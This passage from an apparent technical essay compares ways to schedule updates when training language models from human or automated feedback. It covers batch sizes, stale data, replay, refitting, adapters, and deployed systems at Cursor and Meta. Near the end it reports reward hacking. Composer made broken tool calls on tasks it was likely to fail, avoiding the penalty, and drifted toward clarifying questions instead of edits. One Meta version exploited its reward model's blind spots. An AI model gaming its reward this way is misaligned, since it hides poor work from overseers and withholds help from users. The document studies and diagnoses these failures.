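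The tolerable delay varies between systems. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a small model learned from automatically checked answers in batches of 32 prompts per update. Standard group relative policy optimization did about equally well whether the policy generating the answers stayed fixed for 8 updates or 64 (2,048 prompts), but did worse at 128. *GAC*, however, reports a substantial loss of accuracy for the same algorithm with answers only 16 updates old. On its 8-billion-weight model, two methods designed for old data also scored four to five points lower than training on fresh answers. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* finds that older answers slow early learning.

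Very long delays make training less effective. Dong and colleagues cite a run at Anthropic in which the policy's answers became, on average, over $e^{25}$ (more than 72 billion) times as probable as under the starting model. For a 200-token answer, that is an increase of only about 13% per token, but a dataset from the starting model would hardly ever contain such answers. The GPT-2 experiment is also evidence against very long delays, since its online summaries beat the offline ones. Asghari and colleagues matched offline training with a tenth of the judgements, using a method that included fresh answers.

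The fifth premise is therefore plausible for delays of a few dozen updates and false for a dataset that developers never refresh. Most of the evidence on delays between these extremes comes from programs or reward models that supplied labels instantly, so it doesn't show how much harm the delay does when people are the judges. It also leaves out the effect on users, who have to put up with a known fault until the next release.

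### Keeping the hardware busy

Developers would also have a reason to batch even if every judge were infallible, because graphics processors handle small batches inefficiently. To process a token, a graphics processor must fetch the model's weights from memory, and it can reuse them for other tokens in the same pass. With too few tokens, it spends more time moving data than computing. Marek and colleagues say efficient training needs at least several hundred tokens per device, which can add up to many millions on the large clusters that train leading models.

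A full batch of 4 million tokens would need about 10,000 comparisons between two 200-token answers. When several devices hold copies of the model, they have to exchange gradients before each step, so larger batches require fewer exchanges for the same amount of data.

For human feedback, the waste may matter less than it seems, because the judge's time can cost more than the computer's. In the strict single-judgement loop, the processors also sit idle while a person reads, and filling the gradient batch would not shorten that wait. One way around both problems is to use a reward model, which can keep the processors busy by scoring thousands of new answers even when each feedback batch contains only one judgement.

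Asynchronous training also keeps the processors busy, but the policy may drift from the version that generated the data. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) recommends watching for this drift by tracking signs such as the age of the answers and how much their probabilities have changed.

### Algorithms that need several samples

Some algorithms can't use a batch of one because they compare each result with others. A program might subtract the batch's average reward from each reward and divide by the standard deviation, so that the size of the updates doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. With a single reward $r$, the average is also $r$, so the difference is zero. The standard deviation is zero or undefined, depending on the formula. If it is zero, the program divides zero by zero, unless it adds a small constant to the denominator, in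 which case the result is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward.

Group-based methods make the comparison among several answers to the same prompt, so they need more answers but not necessarily more prompts. GRPO works this way. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a practical drawback, which is that an update has to wait until the policy has finished every answer in the group. Ahmadian and colleagues use a related method, REINFORCE leave-one-out, which compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. For $k$ answers, its gradient estimate is

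$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big[R(y_i,x) - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R(y_j,x)\Big]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

If $k = 1$, the formula divides by zero. But a human comparison already contains two answers. If we give the preferred answer a reward of 1 and the rejected one a reward of 0, and leave out the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

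This is the direction of a DPO update, so one judgement is enough to compute it. The factor of one half, unlike DPO's multiplier, doesn't shrink as the model raises the probability of the judge's preferred response relative to the other.

Dividing by the standard deviation causes a different problem in a group of two. If the two rewards differ, the higher one always becomes the same fixed positive value and the lower one becomes its negative. Scores of 3.01 and 3.00 therefore produce the same update as scores of 5 and 1, so the policy learns as much from a near tie as from a clear win. Larger groups keep some information about the relative gaps between answers.

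Other algorithms avoid the requirement. Plain REINFORCE can compare a single answer's reward with the average of all rewards so far in training, and the DPO loss for each comparison depends only on its own two answers. A developer who wants a gradient batch of one can choose either method. Ahmadian and colleagues found that comparing several answers to the same prompt worked much better than using the running average. If a reward model scores the extra answers, they require more computing time but no more human judgements.

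## Update schedules between one judgement and a large batch

Even with an algorithm that can learn from one comparison at a time, developers have to decide how long each comparison should wait before the policy learns from it. Suppose a service collects 1,000 judgements a day, or one about every 86 seconds. It could update the policy after each one, after every 64, or once a week:

| Judgements per update | Time to collect them | Noise in the average | Closest split it can tell from 50-50 |
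|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 1 | none |
| 64 | 92 minutes | 1/8 | 62 to 38 |
| 7,000 | 1 week | 1/84 | 51.2 to 48.8 |

The two right-hand columns assume independent judgements on a single question, and the last one requires a lead of two standard errors. But real judgements cover many subjects. If one in a hundred concerns washing wool, a batch of 64 has only a 47% chance of containing one, so waiting 92 minutes for the batch hardly makes the policy's advice about wool more reliable. A week's batch contains about 70 of them, enough to cut the noise by a factor of eight.

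Many small updates can average the same judgements as one large batch, so the schedule mainly determines how soon a correction takes effect and which version of the policy the next judge sees. Developers can respond quickly in several ways without letting a few votes change the public model much.

### A fast reward model and a slow policy

The service could update its reward model after every judgement and its policy once a week. The reward model's gradient batch would then be one judgement, but the feedback batch would still be 7,000 judgements, because the same policy writes all of the week's answers, and the release interval wouldn't change. A misread comparison would immediately change some of the reward model's scores, but it couldn't affect the policy until the end of the week, and developers could test the reward model before then.

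A reward model does need fresh comparisons. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators compared replies, and the team trained a new reward model on all the data so far whenever another batch arrived. They then measured how often each reward model agreed with the annotators on each batch from late 2024:

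| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

A reward model did only slightly better than chance on comparisons newer than its training data. Training on the new batch as well raised its accuracy there to over 70% without making it worse on older batches, which the team attributes to keeping the annotators' instructions almost unchanged. Some of the gain may come from similarities between the training and test comparisons within a batch. Even so, a policy that trains for months against a frozen reward model risks following scores that are a poor guide to its current conversations.

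### Replaying old comparisons

Another option is to store past comparisons and mix some of them into each step, as in the earlier example with one new comparison and 63 old ones. This enlarges the gradient batch without changing the feedback batch or the release interval.

Suppose the store holds the latest $N$ comparisons and the program draws 63 of them at random for each step. A comparison then stays in the store for $N$ steps and has a $63/N$ chance of being drawn at each one, so the program reuses it 63 times on average, whatever the size of the store. The size determines how long the program can keep reusing it, which is a week for a store of 7,000 at 1,000 judgements a day. The learning rate has to allow for this reuse, because the service takes 64 times as many steps as it would with ordinary batches of 64.

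Replay makes each step steadier but adds no new evidence. Steps taken during the same week draw on the same 7,000 judgements, so they share the same errors, and a misread comparison is used about 64 times. Replay suits a reward model better than a policy trained directly on comparisons, because answers the policy no longer writes are still valid examples for a reward model.

The main advantage of replaying stored comparisons is that it reduces forgetting. If everyone asks about tax returns for three days, stored comparisons about wool still contribute to the gradient. But a random sample has the same imbalance as the store, so rare subjects remain rare unless the developer samples them more often.

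### Refitting from the starting weights

Instead of adjusting the current weights, developers can go back to the starting model and train it on every comparison collected so far. Nie and colleagues did this for their chat model as well as their reward models, starting each time from the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. The gradient batch can be any ordinary size, because the comparisons come from a file. Refitting therefore doesn't require a particular feedback batch or release interval, but its cost pushes both upwards. If a developer refits after every $m$ judgements and makes one pass each time, collecting $n$ judgements means processing

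$$m + 2m + 3m + \dots + n = \frac{n(n+m)}{2m}$$

comparisons in total. At 1,000 judgements a day, a year of weekly refits processes about 10 million comparisons and a year of daily refits about 67 million. Refitting after every judgement would process 67 billion, whereas incremental updates process each of the 365,000 judgements once. Asghari and colleagues switched to incremental updates for this reason.

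Both schedules appear in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). The researchers used DPO to train a model with 774 million weights to continue film reviews positively and one with 805 million to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged 128 pairs of answers at a time, all written by the latest version of the model. After each round of judgements, the researchers reset the model to its starting weights and trained it on all the judgements so far, in gradient batches of 64. They made 50 passes over the data for the reviews and 70 for the summaries.

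An appendix describes an incremental version that keeps the current weights and takes a single gradient step on the newest judgements instead of refitting. Over 768 judgements about film reviews, it takes six optimizer steps in total, compared with about 2,100 for refitting.

The purpose of both experiments was to compare ways of choosing which pairs to judge. One way was to choose at random. The other was to choose the pairs with the largest gap between the implicit scores, where the model was most certain which answer would win. With refitting, the average win rates over nine runs were:

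| Task | Judgements | Random pairs | Most certain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, against the starting model | 128 | 67% | 68% |
| | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Summaries, against human-written ones | 128 | 51% | 52% |
| | 256 | 55% | 56% |
| | 512 | 56% | 60% |

Choosing the most certain pairs also clearly beat random choice in the incremental version, which the researchers ran three times on film reviews. They call this result promising, but they did not compare the incremental version with refitting, so how much performance is lost in exchange for the saving remains unknown.

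Their selection method could also be risky with human judges. A DPO update is largest when the model is nearly certain and the judge disagrees, which helps if the model is wrong but does harm if the judge made a mistake. GPT-4 repeated its verdict more than 90% of the time on a sample of 50 pairs, whereas people in the small test described earlier repeated only 68% of theirs. A system that chose pairs this way and updated after every human judgement would favour the comparisons where a judge's mistake does the most damage.

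### Growing the batch

Because the noise scale rises as a model learns, a developer could start with small batches and enlarge them later. At 1,000 judgements a day, a batch of 64 fills in 92 minutes, one of 256 in about six hours, and one of 1,024 in just over a day. If every comparison in the batch is new, the feedback batch grows with the gradient batch, and later corrections take longer to reach the policy. The developer can enlarge only the gradient batch by adding replayed comparisons.

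A developer who updates after every judgement can get much of the benefit of a larger batch by lowering the learning rate over time, because smaller steps average judgements in much the same way. Nobody seems to have tested increasing the batch size during training with human comparisons.

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Later batches were generally larger because Meta had taken on more annotators and they had become faster. Over the same period, the share of comparisons that annotators marked as nearly tied rose sharply, because better versions of the model often wrote two good answers.

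Close comparisons need far more votes. With a margin of two standard errors, it takes about 21 votes to tell a 70-to-30 split from an even one, and about 400 for a 55-to-45 split. Meta therefore had more votes just as each vote was becoming less informative. It kept a weekly schedule for at least part of the next generation. When annotators compared answers about images and other media, Meta made weekly updates to the pool of models that wrote them, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

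### Corrections in the prompt or in an adapter

The fastest way to act on a correction is to add a note, such as "Don't recommend hot water for wool," to the text the model reads before answering. This leaves the weights and all three batch sizes unchanged. The note affects the next answer, and deleting it undoes the correction completely. This can work well, since *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) observes that models often revise their behaviour effectively after a user's follow-up message.

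However, the improvement disappears once the feedback leaves the prompt, and keeping every note there makes each request longer. If each note takes 30 tokens, 200 notes add 6,000 tokens to every request. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* proposes moving such improvements into the weights through self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher, with the advantage of having seen the user's follow-up.

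The intended scope of a correction can be unclear. Someone who rejects a hot wash for a wool jumper may mean only that jumper, all wool, or all delicate fabrics. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that a single message may call for several changes under different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for a lasting change. A service can avoid guessing too early by keeping the correction in that user's prompt and changing the shared weights only after enough other people have asked for the same thing.

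Between a note and a change to the shared model there is the adapter, a small set of extra weights that a program adds to a frozen model. In the common design, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, the program adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, so together they contain 65,536 weights, 0.4% as many as $W$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Each user can have a separate adapter with its gradient batch, feedback batch and release interval all set to one, while the shared model keeps its weekly schedule. Removing the adapter restores the shared model exactly.

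### Schedules in deployed systems

Much of the research on learning from live conversations does not update a live model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on a fixed log of real conversations and each user's history. It predicts major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning, but leaves that to future work. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes a method for learning from written feedback that lets developers choose any number of optimizer steps between rounds.

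The best descriptions of running systems come from the companies that operate them, so the figures below are the developers' own:

| System | Feedback behind an update | Time between releases | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 (Jain) | Users' reactions to code suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | None described |
| Composer, 2026 (Jackson and colleagues) | Billions of tokens of user interactions | About 5 hours | Automated coding tests |
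| Meta's characters, 2024–25 (Nie and colleagues) | A filtered sample of conversations, partly labelled by annotators | Roughly a month | Benchmarks, safety review and a week-long trial with users |

Neither of Cursor's accounts gives the gradient batch size. Tab needs fresh data because it is trained with a policy gradient, which requires suggestions written by the version being updated. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. A suggestion therefore has a positive expected reward if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. Since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and most of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that they would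 have rejected.

Jackson and colleagues report that, for Composer, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They also describe two failures. In one, training discarded any example in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Broken calls therefore avoided a penalty, and Composer started making them on tasks where it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

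In the other failure, Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write, so training pushed it towards asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team saw from monitoring that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Both failures came from the reward itself, so using billions of tokens per update did not prevent them.

A short release interval also limits which tests are possible. Meta tested each new version by giving it to about 10% of users for a week and comparing them with another 10% on the current version. Cursor's five-hour cycle would produce 33 more versions in that week, so Cursor relies on automated tests to decide what to release. The cycle also depends on users reacting quickly, which they usually do within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect future tasks to run for hours before anyone looks at the result. Some feedback would then arrive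 after a newer version had replaced the one that did the work.

Meta's slower schedule did not prevent every failure either. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased both how often and how much people used the characters. With the exception, version 12, use among active users fell by 2.9%. In reward-model comparisons, its win rate over its predecessor was 70.7% based on users' conversations but only 43.7% based on internal conversations. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into areas where the reward model was unreliable. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning, which in effect limits how far the policy can move in one release. Their main measure is engagement, so the gains don't show that the characters' answers became more accurate or more useful.

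Fresh data helped here too. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. The first copy increased use among active users by 10.6% relative to the second.

In another of their experiments, three annotators judged each pair of replies. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen vote per pair reached about 71% accuracy on unanimous pairs, as did a model trained only on unanimous pairs. When the test used single votes instead, the trained models barely differed from an untrained one. With 1,000 judgements a day, the service could therefore collect one vote per pair for training, but it should collect several per pair for the smaller test set.

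### A public model and a private one

A service that collects 1,000 judgements a day from many people on a public model can compromise by updating an internal copy every 92 minutes and releasing a tested version each week. The frequent updates let judges see answers from a recent version. One judge's mistake has little effect on the internal copy and is even less likely to reach users.

The same schedule is too slow for one person's private model. Someone who makes ten judgements a day needs more than six days to fill a batch of 64 and almost two years to reach 7,000. But each judgement is also better evidence of what the model should do, because a private model is supposed to learn its owner's taste, whereas differences in taste add noise to a public model's training. If the owner repeats 68% of choices, as in the earlier test, those choices are about as consistent as votes on a question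 that splits people 80 to 20. Measured by the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, one such judgement provides about as much evidence as three public votes on a 70-to-30 question. A mistaken update also affects only one person, who can delete the adapter.

It would therefore be reasonable to put the owner's corrections in the prompt immediately and train an adapter on them overnight. Kongsilp (2026) tested similar nightly training in *Learning through Discernment*, though with simulated users and accepted attempts instead of comparisons. A model with 0.6 billion weights handled 30 requests a day in a simulated online shop. A second small model classified each attempt as successful or not, based on the user's reaction. Each night, the program trained an adapter on that day's accepted attempts and the most recent earlier ones, up to 150 examples in total.

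With perfect information about which attempts had succeeded, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When it learned from users' reactions instead, learning from a single failed attempt could ruin it. In 20 such runs, seven models learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those finished two weeks with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and that one had never learned anything. The first night's training contained at most six attempts, so a single failure could make up most of it.

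The failures got into the training data because users were polite. In one case, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. Unsuccessful attempts also tended to be longer. In the early experiments, each action was a separate training example, so a failure of 15 actions counted four or five times as much as a typical success. When Kongsilp gave every attempt equal weight and waited for five new ones before training, two of five models still collapsed, compared with three of five before. With so few runs, that difference could be chance. Replay made recovery harder because a collapsed model produced no good attempts to replace the bad ones stored for replay.

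A stricter reader, which accepted only clear verdicts, excluded most failed attempts but left the model about two attempts a day to learn from. Four of the five models trained with it scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open. A related problem occurred when the model judged its own work while able to see the user's comments. Its score fell in the second week, even in runs that halved the learning rate every four days.

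Kongsilp also tried the method on customer-service tasks, with simulated customers who could not see whether the model had changed their booking correctly. They often sincerely thanked the model for work it had done wrong, and 80% of the conversations it learned from were failures. A larger batch would not have removed an error that so many customers shared.
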